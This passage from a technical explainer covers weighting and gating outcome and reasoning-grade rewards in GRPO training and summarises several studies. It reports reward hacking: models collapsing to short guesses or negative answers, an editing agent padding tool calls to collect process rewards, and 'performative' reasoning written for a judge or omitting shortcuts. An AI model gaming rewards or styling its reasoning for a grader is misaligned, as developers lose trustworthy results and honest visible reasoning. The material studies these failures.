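| 90% | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 99.9% | 0.016 | 0.05 |

The outcome score starts with five times the pull of the grade and ends with a third of it, although nobody has touched w. To give the two components equal pull, a developer would need

w = sd(J) / (sd(O) + sd(J)),

which is 0.17 when half the answers are right, 0.25 at 90% and 0.5 at 99%. These figures treat the two scores as unrelated. If better grades tend to go with right answers, the components push the same way and it is harder to separate their effects.

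In forecasting tournaments too, the component with the larger weight can have less effect on differences in the combined score. Over a long season, forecasters' average outcome scores might have a standard deviation of only 0.02, while their grades have one of 0.1. If accuracy gets 80% of the weight and grades get 20%, the weighted standard deviations are 0.016 for accuracy and 0.02 for grades.

*Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, warns that high-variance components can dominate GRPO training even when the others have substantial weights. *GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) provides a measured example from a test environment for AI agents that do data science tasks, such as predicting which customers will leave a bank. Its process reward gives 55% of the weight to predictive performance, 30% to the quality of the code and working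 methods, and 15% to the plan, before deducting penalties. Across seven ways of organising the agents' work, the average contribution from performance ranged from 0.41 to 0.51. The contribution from code quality ranged only from 0.27 to 0.28, so it did almost nothing to separate the seven, even though it had more than half the weight of performance.

### Groups with identical outcomes

GRPO compares a response only with others to the same prompt, so what counts is the spread within each group. In the earlier example where all four answers were wrong, the weight cancelled and the grades alone drove learning. The same happens when every answer is right. If J̄ is the average grade, the advantage in either case is

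(1 − w)(J − J̄) / [(1 − w)sd(J)] = (J − J̄) / sd(J).

The judge therefore has as much influence at w = 0.99 as at w = 0.01. Its influence disappears only at w = 1, where the rewards are identical. In practice, GRPO software usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the judge's influence also shrinks when w is extremely close to 1.

Grades affect a response's advantage much more when all the answers in its group are right than when only some are. Suppose w = 0.8 and the grades have a standard deviation of 0.1 and are unrelated to correctness. If half the answers are right, a grade one standard deviation above average adds about 0.05 to the response's advantage. If all the answers are right, the same grade adds 1, or twenty times as much.

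Groups in which the responses are all right or all wrong become common as a model improves. With eight responses per prompt and an independent 90% chance that each is right, all eight are right 43% of the time. At 99%, all eight are right 92% of the time. Real problems vary in difficulty, which makes such groups even more common at the same average accuracy.

Whether this does harm depends on what the grades measure. A good judge can reward the response that made the most progress when every answer is wrong. But when every answer is right, the responses may differ little in quality, and the grades may mostly reflect noise or the judge's preference for long explanations.

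A developer can discard uniform groups, but this loses any useful grades on problems the model can't yet solve. The developer can also drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The advantage in a uniform group is then (1 − w)(J − J̄), so the weight affects its size again. Choosing suitable problems also helps. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, recommend training on problems that a model usually fails on a single attempt but solves if it gets many, and rechecking which problems qualify as the model improves. Their reason was that such problems teach the model most, but training on them also keeps some variation in the outcome scores.

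### Normalising each score separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose a different fix. Their method calculates one advantage from the outcome scores and another from the grades, each with its own average and standard deviation, and only then combines them:

advantage = w × (outcome advantage) + (1 − w) × (grade advantage).

A final step rescales the results across the whole batch of prompts so that adding more components doesn't make the training updates larger.

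Normalising each reward separately removes differences in spread between the rewards within a mixed group, so the stated weights more closely reflect each reward's influence. It can also change which responses training encourages. The table uses the four responses from the explanation of GRPO again, with w = 0.5 and without the final rescaling.

| Response | O | J | Ordinary GRPO | Separate normalisation |
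|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | +1.63 | +1.02 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.00 | +0.47 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | −0.82 | −0.74 |
| D | 0 | 0.4 | −0.82 | −0.74 |

Ordinary GRPO is neutral towards B, the well-argued wrong answer, but separate normalisation encourages it. The outcome scores in this group have a standard deviation of 0.43 and the grades only 0.17, so putting them on the same scale increases the judge's influence. A developer would have to raise w to about 0.72 to make training neutral towards B again. Developers who switch methods but keep the old weight may therefore get a different balance from the one they tested.

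When all outcomes in a group are the same, the outcome advantage is zero, so only the grade advantage remains, multiplied by (1 − w). The weight now limits the judge's influence, as long as outcomes vary within other groups in the batch. If they don't vary within any group, the final rescaling cancels the weight. Separate normalisation also magnifies trivial grade differences in every group, whereas ordinary GRPO does this mainly when outcomes are the same.

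Liu and colleagues were mainly concerned with the information GRPO loses by adding scores before normalising them. Suppose a task has two pass-or-fail criteria and a group has two responses, one of which meets neither. GRPO gives the other response the same advantage whether it meets one criterion or both. With separate normalisation, the advantage is twice as large for meeting both. They also describe three responses that each meet exactly one criterion, so their totals are equal and GRPO provides no learning signal. Separate normalisation produces an advantage for each criterion, but the two cancel when added with equal weights.

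In their tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call software tools from rewards for correct calls and correct format. Separate normalisation raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%, and the share of responses in the correct format from 76.3% to 80.7%. Dropping the division by the standard deviation instead gave 29.3% accuracy, and the model never learned the format. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) has since used separate normalisation, with a weighted sum, to train a model that answers questions by searching.

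Even this method doesn't make a model's behaviour follow the reward weights. Liu and colleagues trained models on maths problems with separate rewards for answering correctly and for staying under 4,000 tokens. Keeping responses short is much easier than getting them right, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dipped. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 and left the weight on correctness at 1. The share of overlong responses on a hard competition test changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points under either method. The share clearly rose only when the weight on length was cut to 0.25.

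A reasoning grade differs from a length limit, but some things that judges reward, such as a sentence about past cases, are just as easy to supply. Once a model has learned an easy way to earn a bonus with little loss of accuracy, halving the bonus still leaves an incentive to use it.

### Why many developers left the grade out

Giving graded reasoning no weight avoids all these difficulties, and DeepSeek did this for R1's reasoning training in early 2025. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, report that learned process rewards have seen limited use in reinforcement learning because having people label individual steps is expensive and the resulting reward models are especially easy to hack. They knew of only four papers that had used GRPO with step-level rewards.

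Training on outcomes alone also provides information about individual steps. Suppose three of a group's responses begin with the same words and then diverge, and two of the three reach the right answer. The two correct responses raise the probability of the shared opening, and the incorrect one lowers it. Sullivan and Koller prove that, under common training settings, this is equivalent to giving the opening a process score of 2/3, the average outcome of the responses that share it. They also found that responses often overlap enough in practice for this to matter.

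These hidden process scores still come entirely from outcomes. An opening that contains a mistake gets a high score if the answers that follow it happen to be right. If all the outcomes in a group are the same, the hidden scores are also the same. A separate process score is worth adding only if it provides information that the outcomes don't.

### A process score that a program can verify

The best case for a heavy process weight comes from arithmetic, where a program can check every step. Zhang and colleagues generated word problems from diagrams showing how each quantity depends on others. One problem describes the numbers of schools of different types in three cities and asks how many public high schools one city has. A program compares each step of a written solution with the correct intermediate value from the diagram, and the process score is the share of steps that are right.

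The experiments used a model with 100 million parameters, tiny by current standards. It was trained first on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then with GRPO on problems with 11 to 14, and tested on problems with 15 to 20. Of the weighted blends tested, 0.2 on the outcome and 0.8 on the process gave the best balance between right answers and sound reasoning. Rewards that included the process score raised pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, by 4–5% on the longer problems. A stricter scheme that gave a reward for a right answer only if every step was correct also did well.

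A solution counted as correct only if its final answer and all its steps were correct, which favours process rewards. Some of the gain may therefore come from fewer errors in the steps on problems that the model was already answering correctly.

The outcome also mattered more than its weight of 0.2 suggests. Suppose one solution is right throughout, and another gets the last quarter of its steps wrong and so reaches a wrong answer. The first earns 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, and the second earns 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Half of the 0.4 gap comes from the outcome and half from the process, although the process has four times the weight. This is because a wrong answer reduces the outcome score to zero, while the process score falls only by the share of steps that are wrong.

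The two scores could hardly conflict in this experiment, because a solution with every step right has the right answer. A model that maximises the process score therefore also maximises the outcome score. When all the answers to a problem are wrong, only the process score guides training, which does no harm because it rewards real progress.

### An AI judge in video editing

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested a process score from an AI judge on much longer tasks. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The four types of task were selecting shots, putting them in order, trimming them, and finishing the sound and transitions. In each turn, the model took an action, such as looking at some frames or running an editing tool, and then read the result. The researchers trained it on 716 tasks from 43 films and tested it on 81 tasks from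 six other films.

Gemini 3.8 Flash graded each turn, and the researchers averaged three of its judgments. These grades covered the model's actions as well as its reasoning, so the experiment is about process rewards in general, not only visible reasoning. For each turn, training used

advantage = outcome advantage + λ × process advantage,

with the two normalised separately. In one version λ stayed at 0.5 for all 50 training updates. That isn't the same as w = 0.5, because the outcome has a weight of 1. The process has a third of the total weight, which corresponds to w = 0.67. In another version, λ stayed at 0.5 until update 20, faded to zero over updates 20 to 30 and remained there.

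| Task | Before training | Outcome only | Fixed process weight | Fading process weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting shots | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Ordering shots | 0.303 | 0.500 | about 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Trimming shots | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Sound and transitions | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Overall | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |

With the fixed weight, process scores kept rising while outcome scores fell after update 30. The model averaged 166 tool calls per attempt, against 52 with outcome-only training, and looked at 144 frames instead of 84. It ran out of budget on 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3%. Its shot-selection score fell to 0.482, barely above the 0.478 it would have got by selecting every available shot.

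Each of those extra turns may have deserved a good grade, since checking another frame is usually sensible and the process score had no penalty for extra turns. If all the attempts at a task ran out of budget, their outcome scores would have been about equally bad, so training would have depended mainly on the judge's grades. The outcome score would then have done little to discourage the extra turns that caused the failures.

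With the fading weight, the model kept some of what it had learned from the judge. It still looked at 130 frames per attempt and wrote more reasoning per turn than in either of the other versions, but it ran out of budget on only 6.2% of attempts. Zhao and colleagues chose the fading period after seeing how training went with the fixed weight, so another team might not know when to start fading. They also didn't try a lower fixed weight, which might have prevented the decline or only delayed it.

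Fading would work less smoothly in ordinary GRPO. When every answer in a group has the same outcome, the judge's influence stays the same as w moves gradually towards 1, then suddenly disappears when w is practically 1. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by normalising the scores separately and not rescaling them across the batch, so the judge's influence shrank in proportion to λ.

The overall improvement from 0.413 to 0.447 calls for some caution because an AI model also helped score the outcomes. A program alone scored the selecting and ordering tasks, and fading did slightly worse than outcome-only training on one of them and better on the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied 60% of the score for trimming and all of it for sound and transitions, which accounts for nearly nine tenths of the overall gain. Different models judged process and outcome, but both come from Google's Gemini family and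 may share preferences. Each score averages four evaluations of one trained model, which doesn't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

### Why the two experiments disagree

A weight of 0.8 on the process score in the arithmetic study was safer than a weight of a third in video editing, most likely because the arithmetic score was more accurate. The model could raise that score only by getting more steps right, and enough right steps always produced the right answer. In video editing, the judge assessed whether each turn looked useful, so the model could take many useful-looking turns and still have nothing to submit.

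Task length also matters, because longer tasks give reasons for both a lower and a higher weight on process rewards. An agent with dozens of turns has much more room to collect process rewards without finishing than a model writing a solution with a dozen steps. But outcome scores are also least informative on long tasks, because GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same outcome advantage. In the untrained model's attempts at sound and transitions, which averaged 87 turns, the process judge rated 17% of turns as positive and 36% as negative, a difference that a single score for the whole attempt can't capture. On the other three types of task, which averaged 15 to 22 turns, positive turns were much more common than negative ones.

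This fits the results by task. Sound and transitions was the only task type on which even the fixed process weight beat outcome-only training. On the shorter tasks, the outcome score was already a good guide, and the process score mostly added ways to waste turns. The fit is not strong evidence, though, because the same judge supplied the process rewards and rated the turns. The two studies also used very different models and measures of success, and neither varied the accuracy of the process score on a fixed task. An experiment that added errors to the arithmetic checker would show how much accuracy a weight of 0.8 requires.

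### Telling agents to maximise the process reward

Tsymbalov and colleagues ran a related test in the data-science environment, without any training. They told some agents to maximise the process reward and gave others the ordinary instructions. Eight language models each worked on ten tasks, giving 480 runs for each set of instructions. A hidden test measured quality on a scale where 0 matches a simple baseline and 1 matches a strong reference solution, and unfinished runs counted as 0.

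| Instructions | Process reward | Quality on the hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.600 | 0.754 |
| Maximise the reward, criteria hidden | 0.602 | 0.704 |
| Maximise the reward, criteria named | 0.614 | 0.715 |

The agents gained almost no reward and did worse work. In a further 120 runs, the researchers told agents to pursue the reward and deliberately avoid solving the task. These agents scored 0.083 lower in quality and 0.027 lower in reward than matched ordinary runs, so the reward was not easy to exploit through instructions alone. But training gives a model many more chances to find a weakness.

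The researchers checked whether the result depended on the weights by swapping those for performance and code quality and recalculating the process reward from the finished runs. Before final submission, the agents told to maximise the process reward still scored 0.021 higher with the criteria hidden and 0.026 higher with them named. But those agents had worked under the original weights, so the calculation doesn't show what they would have done under the new ones.

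A smaller experiment did change the weights while agents worked. One model attempted five tasks under 15 weightings, with 120 runs per weighting. Average quality ranged from 0.496 to 0.550, compared with 0.521 for the original weights, and none of the differences from the original was statistically significant. Quality was 0.531 when the reward counted only performance and 0.529 when it ignored performance. The model could see its reward during a run but did not train on it, and each run allowed at most eight calls to the model, so the weights had little opportunity to change its behaviour.

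The weights made more difference to how well the reward tracked quality. When the researchers recalculated the reward for 3,360 finished runs, its average correlation with quality within tasks was 0.24 when only performance counted, 0.18 with the original weights and 0.05 when only code quality counted. The reward was even less reliable for comparing the seven ways of organising the work. The one that gave agents no guidance about stages had the highest average process reward, 0.647, but the lowest quality on the hidden test, 0.527. Its scored solutions were good, but only 69% of its runs ended in a valid submission.

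## Paying for good reasoning only when the answer is right

Adding a reasoning grade to the accuracy reward gives a model credit for good reasoning even when its answer is wrong, so it can sometimes get a higher reward by writing reasoning the judge likes than by being right. Counting the grade only when the answer is right removes that option. In several experiments, this protected accuracy where simply adding the two rewards had lowered it. But it can leave a model with nothing to learn from on hard problems, and it is difficult to apply to forecasts, which are rarely simply right or wrong.

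### Four cases, three rules

The table compares three ways to combine the outcome score O with the reasoning grade J, which is 0.8 for good reasoning and 0.2 for bad. The sum is 0.5O + 0.5J, and the product is O × J. The bonus rule rewards only right answers, giving 0.5 for the answer and up to 0.5 more for the reasoning behind it.

| Answer | Reasoning | Sum | Product | Bonus if right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
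| Right | Good | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Right | Bad | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Good | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Bad | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the sum, better reasoning adds 0.3 whether or not the answer is right. Under the other two rules it adds nothing to a wrong answer. The product and the bonus differ in how they treat a right answer with bad reasoning, such as a lucky guess. In symbols, the bonus rule is

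R = O[w + (1 − w)J],

and the product is the same rule with w = 0.

These differences affect which way of working earns the highest reward. Suppose a model can work carefully, concentrate on a polished write-up, or take shortcuts. For simplicity, suppose also that each approach's average reasoning grade is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

| Approach | Answers right | Grade | Sum | Product | Bonus if right |
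|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 60% | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Polished write-up | 40% | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Shortcuts | 90% | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.54 |

Polished reasoning scores highest under the sum, careful work under the product, and shortcuts under the bonus. Lowering w from 0.5 to 0.4 in the bonus rule would make careful work score highest there too. Whether that is an improvement depends on the purpose, since someone who only needs answers would prefer the shortcuts, which are right 90% of the time.

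### Why a sum can favour the easier reward

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when developers add a second reward to a reward for correctness. The paper uses its title term for cases where the policy that earns the most combined reward does worse at what the developer wanted. This can happen even if each reward is sensible by itself.

Suppose the second reward is for short answers. One approach always gives a short answer but is right only 10% of the time. Another is right 91% of the time but gives a short answer only 10% of the time. With equal weights, the first averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 and the second averages 0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.505. The first approach therefore gets a higher reward despite being wrong 90% of the time, because short answers are easier to produce reliably than correct ones.

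In the general model, η is the chance that a response earns both rewards. When a response aimed at the right answer doesn't earn both, it still has a chance ρ of being right. With equal weights, the easy approach leads by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)/2.

This is positive unless η or ρ is 1. In the example, η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, which gives the gap of 0.045.

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then moves towards using the easy approach every time, even if the model starts out preferring the other one. The result covers any rule for combining the two rewards that treats them interchangeably, gives more for earning one than for earning neither, and gives at least as much for earning both as for earning one. The proof assumes a single problem, pass-or-fail rewards, average updates instead of random sampling, and only three possible approaches, one of which earns nothing. It also assumes that the easy approach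 always earns the second reward.

The easy approach can take over slowly. In a calculation with the same η and ρ, the model started with a 45% chance of aiming for the right answer and a 5% chance of taking the easy approach. It first moved towards right answers, then reversed, and took about 10,000 updates to reach a 99% chance of taking the easy approach.

Li and colleagues propose a gate:

R = O(1 + λA)/(1 + λ),

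where A is the second reward and λ sets the size of its bonus. With λ = 1, this is the bonus rule from the first table, with A in place of J. In the example, the easy approach now earns 0.10 and the accurate one still earns 0.505. In the same simplified model, they prove that training converges on the approach aimed at right answers for any positive λ, provided it sometimes succeeds.

The full method also chooses which reward to use as the gate. It trains the model briefly on each reward alone and picks the one that changes the model's output least, on the theory that exploitable rewards cause larger changes. This procedure picked correctness in every test. An organiser who already trusts the outcome score can skip this step.

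### What happened in training

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on maths problems. In one version, the second reward was for responses under 200 tokens. In another, it was for negative final answers, which were correct on only about 5% of problems. The table reports pass@4, the share of problems the model solves at least once in four attempts.

| Reward | Pass@4, brevity | Average tokens, brevity | Pass@4, negative answers |
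|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| 90% correctness, 10% second reward | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Paid only if both are met | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

The model learned to write only a guess when trained with the equal sum and the brevity reward. The gate made responses 44% shorter than correctness-only training did and kept most of the accuracy.

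Rewarding a response only when it meets both conditions, which is the same as multiplying the scores when they are 0 or 1, failed as badly as adding them. A long correct solution earned nothing, while a nine-token guess earned the full reward whenever it was right, which was about a fifth of the time. So a rule that makes the reward depend on correctness must also give some reward to correct answers that fail the second condition.

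Lowering the weight on the second reward did not reliably prevent collapse. With a smaller Qwen model and the negative-answer reward, the researchers tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with almost all answers negative and accuracy of 2–3%, against 31% for correctness-only training. On Qwen3-4B, a weight of 0.1 worked with the negative-answer reward but not with the brevity reward. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with the equal sum and the negative-answer reward collapsed late, matching correctness-only training for most of the run before falling from about 70% accuracy to 4%.

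These second rewards were for brevity, a negative answer or, in programming tests, speed, rather than for reasoning. A model that hasn't solved the problem should find it harder to earn a high grade from a careful judge than a reward for writing fewer than 200 tokens. The danger is greatest when a judge gives high grades to a style that the model can produce on every problem.

The gate also made short wrong answers more common in the smaller model. They made up about 7% of responses after correctness-only training and 39% after training with the gate, even though the gate never rewarded them. A model writes its response before the answer is checked, so a habit it learns from right answers can spread to wrong ones. A gated reasoning grade could likewise teach a model to write in the judge's preferred style even when its answer is wrong.

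### Gates that use reasoning grades

Posterior-GRPO, a method for training models to write code, counts the reasoning grade only when the program passes its tests. *SAIL-RL* (Shu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains models to answer questions about images. An AI judge checks whether the reasoning is logical, whether it fits the image and known facts, and whether the answer follows from it. The reasoning grade is the average of these three yes-or-no checks. The model also decides whether a question needs step-by-step reasoning, and scores 1 or 0 for that decision. The main part of the reward multiplies the decision score, the reasoning grade and the score for a correct answer, so a lucky guess on a question that called for reasoning earns nothing from this part.

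The researchers compared this product with the average of the same three scores. On two of the benchmarks, they also tested removing the reasoning grade.

| Reward | MathVision | LogicVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 47.3 | 61.4 | – |
| Average of the three scores | 46.1 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| Product of the three scores | 49.4 | 63.8 | 66.1 |

Averaging in the grades did slightly worse than ignoring them, while multiplying did better than both. But the average gave correctness only a third of the weight, and giving it more might have worked better. Gaps of one to three points could also partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

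Asking the judge for yes-or-no decisions gave results 2.1 to 4.4 points higher than asking for scores between 0 and 1. Shu and colleagues suggest that judges can't consistently tell reasoning worth 0.7 from reasoning worth 0.8. Replacing the judge with a smaller open model lowered results by only about one point.

The condition can also be reversed, so that a correct answer earns a reward only if the reasoning is good. Zhang and colleagues tested a strict version of this rule on arithmetic problems. A program checked the steps, so the model couldn't earn the reward by writing persuasively, but it also got no credit for a solution with one faulty step. Such a strict rule would be much riskier with an AI judge.

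### When every answer is wrong

If good reasoning is rewarded only when the answer is right, a model has nothing to learn from when all its attempts at a problem fail. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, eight attempts all fail 66% of the time. *VeriGate* reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got no reward on 45.6% of problems in a standard maths training set and 82.9% of those in a harder one. After a pass through the training data, the figures were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

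*VeriGate* therefore uses the opposite gate. When some attempts in a group are right and others wrong, only correctness counts. When all are wrong, a process reward model scores the steps. The training algorithm then credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, and compares these totals across the group.

The gate limited the damage from process scores. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, a model trained only on the product of its step scores got 14.2% right. Using those scores only when every attempt failed raised this to 39.6%, about the same as outcome-only GRPO at 39.8%. The full method, which gives more detailed credit for steps, reached 41.6%. An outcome-only variant that drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation reached 44.4%, so on this test that change helped more than adding process scores.

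Adding later steps' scores to each step's total may also favour long solutions. If a ten-step solution scores 0.6 on every step, its first step gets a total of 6. The first step of a five-step solution that scores 0.9 on every step gets only 4.5. *VeriGate* proves that shifting or rescaling all the totals for a problem by the same amount changes nothing, but that doesn't rule out an advantage for extra steps.

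PROGRS, the method in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, uses process scores on every problem but prevents them from raising the average reward for wrong answers. Within each group of answers, it centres the wrong answers' scores by subtracting their average from each one. Right answers keep their full scores. In one example, a fluent but wrong solution scored 0.736 when the wrong answers averaged 0.643, so its bonus shrank to 0.093. Centring the right answers' scores as well lowered performance in early tests, because it reduced the gap between right and wrong answers.

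The effect is easiest to see with the four responses from the explanation of GRPO, where only A is right. The table adds the grades to the outcome advantage at full strength.

| Response | Grade | Outcome advantage | With raw grade | With centred grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.6 | +1.73 | +2.33 | +2.33 |
| B (wrong) | 0.8 | −0.58 | +0.22 | −0.31 |
| C (wrong) | 0.4 | −0.58 | −0.18 | −0.71 |
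| D (wrong) | 0.4 | −0.58 | −0.18 | −0.71 |

With raw grades, training encourages B's well-argued wrong answer. With centring, training discourages that answer, but less than it discourages C's and D's. If all four answers were wrong, the grades would still rank them.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PROGRS got 74.92% on MATH-500. Without centring it got 67.78%, slightly below the 68.40% from outcome-only training with the same number of attempts per problem. But on problems from the 2023 AMC, a US maths contest, raw process scores gave 54.0%, against 48.75% for outcomes alone, and centring raised this to 59.0%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PROGRS again did best on MATH-500, but on the AMC problems it got 57.0%, against 66.0% for outcome-only training.

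The three approaches therefore give the judge influence at different times.

| Rule | Some answers right | All wrong | All right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus only for right answers | Outcomes, plus grades among right answers | No learning | Grades alone |
| *VeriGate* | Outcomes alone | Step scores alone | No learning |
| PROGRS | Outcomes, plus grades | Grades alone | Every answer encouraged, higher-graded ones more |

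### When the judge is wrong

If the reward is the reasoning grade multiplied by the outcome score, a grade of zero cancels the reward for a right answer. If good reasoning instead earns a bonus when the answer is right, a low grade can only remove the bonus. This difference matters most on hard problems, where judges are less reliable. *VeriGate* found that process scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500, but that many right solutions to harder problems got low scores.

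If a rule requires every step to pass, correct solutions with more steps are more likely to be rejected by mistake. A judge that wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, will reject 46% of perfect twelve-step solutions.

Even the bonus rule can discourage a right answer in ordinary GRPO when every answer in a group is right, because only the grades then distinguish the answers. Suppose the judge gives seven of eight right answers 0.8 and mistakenly gives the other 0.7. That answer gets an advantage of −2.65, so training strongly discourages it. *VeriGate* avoids this by ignoring grades when all the answers are right.

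### Gating a probabilistic forecast

A 70% forecast isn't simply right or wrong, so an organiser who wants to pay for reasoning only when the answer is right has to decide what counts as right. That choice can remove the incentive a proper scoring rule gives forecasters to report their honest probabilities.

Suppose accuracy gets 80% of the weight, and the organiser adds the reasoning bonus only if the outcome score is at least 0.9. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster can reach 0.9 only by giving the actual result a probability of at least 68.4%. Someone who thinks an event has a 60% chance and reports 60% can never earn the bonus, but reporting 69% would earn it whenever the event happened. The table shows this forecaster's expected reward if the rationale gets 0.8 either way.

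| Rule | Reports 60% | Reports 69% |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.768 | 0.762 |
| Product | 0.608 | 0.602 |
| Bonus if the forecast is on the right side of 50% | 0.704 | 0.698 |
| Bonus if the outcome score is at least 0.9 | 0.608 | 0.698 |

Only the 0.9 threshold rewards exaggeration. With a threshold of 0.5, forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, because they are most likely to earn the bonus by choosing the side they think more likely. This assumes, as before, that the grade doesn't depend on the reported probability.

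With the gate at 50%, the bonus still depends heavily on luck. A forecaster who correctly judges an event to be 70% likely loses the bonus 30% of the time, however good the rationale. If the event is 55% likely, they lose it 45% of the time. Forecasters therefore have less reason to write good rationales for the most uncertain questions, where readers may need them most.

Multiplying the rationale grade by the outcome score avoids the sudden loss. If the event forecast at 70% doesn't happen, the outcome score is still 0.51, so a rationale graded 0.8 gets a reward of 0.41 instead of zero. But multiplication rewards uninformative forecasts too highly, because a 50% forecast always gets an outcome score of 0.75. With a perfect rationale, its reward is 0.75, while an honest and well-founded 90% forecast with a rationale graded 0.8 averages about 0.73.

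Multiplying the grade by the forecaster's improvement over the crowd would remove the reward for matching a crowd at 50%. It would also penalize unlucky forecasters more when their rationales are good. If the crowd said 60% and the forecaster said 70%, the forecaster scores 0.13 worse than the crowd when the event doesn't happen. A grade of 0.8 turns that into a loss of 0.10, while a grade of 0.2 turns it into a loss of 0.03.

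An organiser can reduce the role of luck by applying the gate to a whole season, for example by paying reasoning bonuses only to forecasters whose average score beats the crowd's. But even over 100 questions, luck can leave a good forecaster with a worse score than the crowd. Forecasters close to the threshold near the end of the season would also have a reason to gamble, as they do in a contest for a single prize.

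Making a reward depend on the real outcome also delays it until the question resolves, which gives up one of the main advantages of grading reasoning. The delay doesn't matter when developers train a model on past events, and it is usually acceptable in a tournament with questions lasting a few months. For a question about 2100, the reward would have to depend on a substitute for the outcome, such as a reciprocal score.

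Waiting would let judges read only the rationales that qualify for a bonus, but it would also expose them to outcome bias.

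## Reasoning written for the judge

Researchers call a model's visible reasoning "performative" when the model keeps writing out steps after it has settled on an answer, styles its text to earn a higher grade, or leaves out something a judge would mark down, such as a shortcut. The first can happen even if nobody grades the reasoning, but the other two require a judge. Removing the judge therefore won't stop the extra steps, and adding one to discourage shortcuts may only teach a model to stop mentioning them.

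### Writing after the answer is settled

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared how early a model's final answer can be detected from its internal state and from its text. They gave two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, four-option multiple-choice questions and used three methods at many points in each chain of thought. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the final answer from the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). They also interrupted the model and made it answer at once. Finally, they gave the text so far to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether the reasoning had reached an answer yet.

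On MMLU-Redux, a set of fairly easy questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, well before Gemini could find an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The table shows the difference between the probe's and Gemini's rates of improvement, where 0 means they improved at the same rate.

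| Model | Easy questions (MMLU-Redux) | Hard questions (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is clear for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS. The measure compares rates, so a probe that stayed ahead of the text by a constant margin would also score 0. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the text revealed everything.

On an easy question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change. On a Python question, by contrast, the probe's initial prediction was an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38, the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the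 text and the probe's prediction changed.

On easy questions, much of the later text improved accuracy little. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, and using the probe's answer, kept 97% of the model's accuracy on MMLU-Redux with 68% fewer tokens.

This extra text can arise without a judge rewarding it. A reward for correct answers is the same whether the model stops at once or goes over the options three more times, and DeepSeek avoided learned graders in R1's reasoning training.

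### Whether changes of mind are real

If a model only pretended to reconsider, it should do so just as often when its answer was never in doubt. Boppana and colleagues checked this in 522 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to easy questions. In 215 of them, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Backtracks, sudden realisations and reconsiderations together occurred 0.020 times per step in these responses, compared with 0.045 in the rest. Backtracks alone occurred 0.001 times per step in these responses and 0.003 in the rest.

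A written change of mind is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty. But such changes were still nearly half as common when the probe detected no uncertainty, so either some of them were for show or the probe missed something. The timing was also inconsistent. On easy questions, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction, but this didn't hold on hard questions. In GPT-OSS, the written change tended to come before the shift.

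Grading the reasoning could make this evidence less reliable. If judges gave credit for considering alternatives, a model could get that credit by writing "wait" and checking an option it had already ruled out.

### Steps that don't affect the answer

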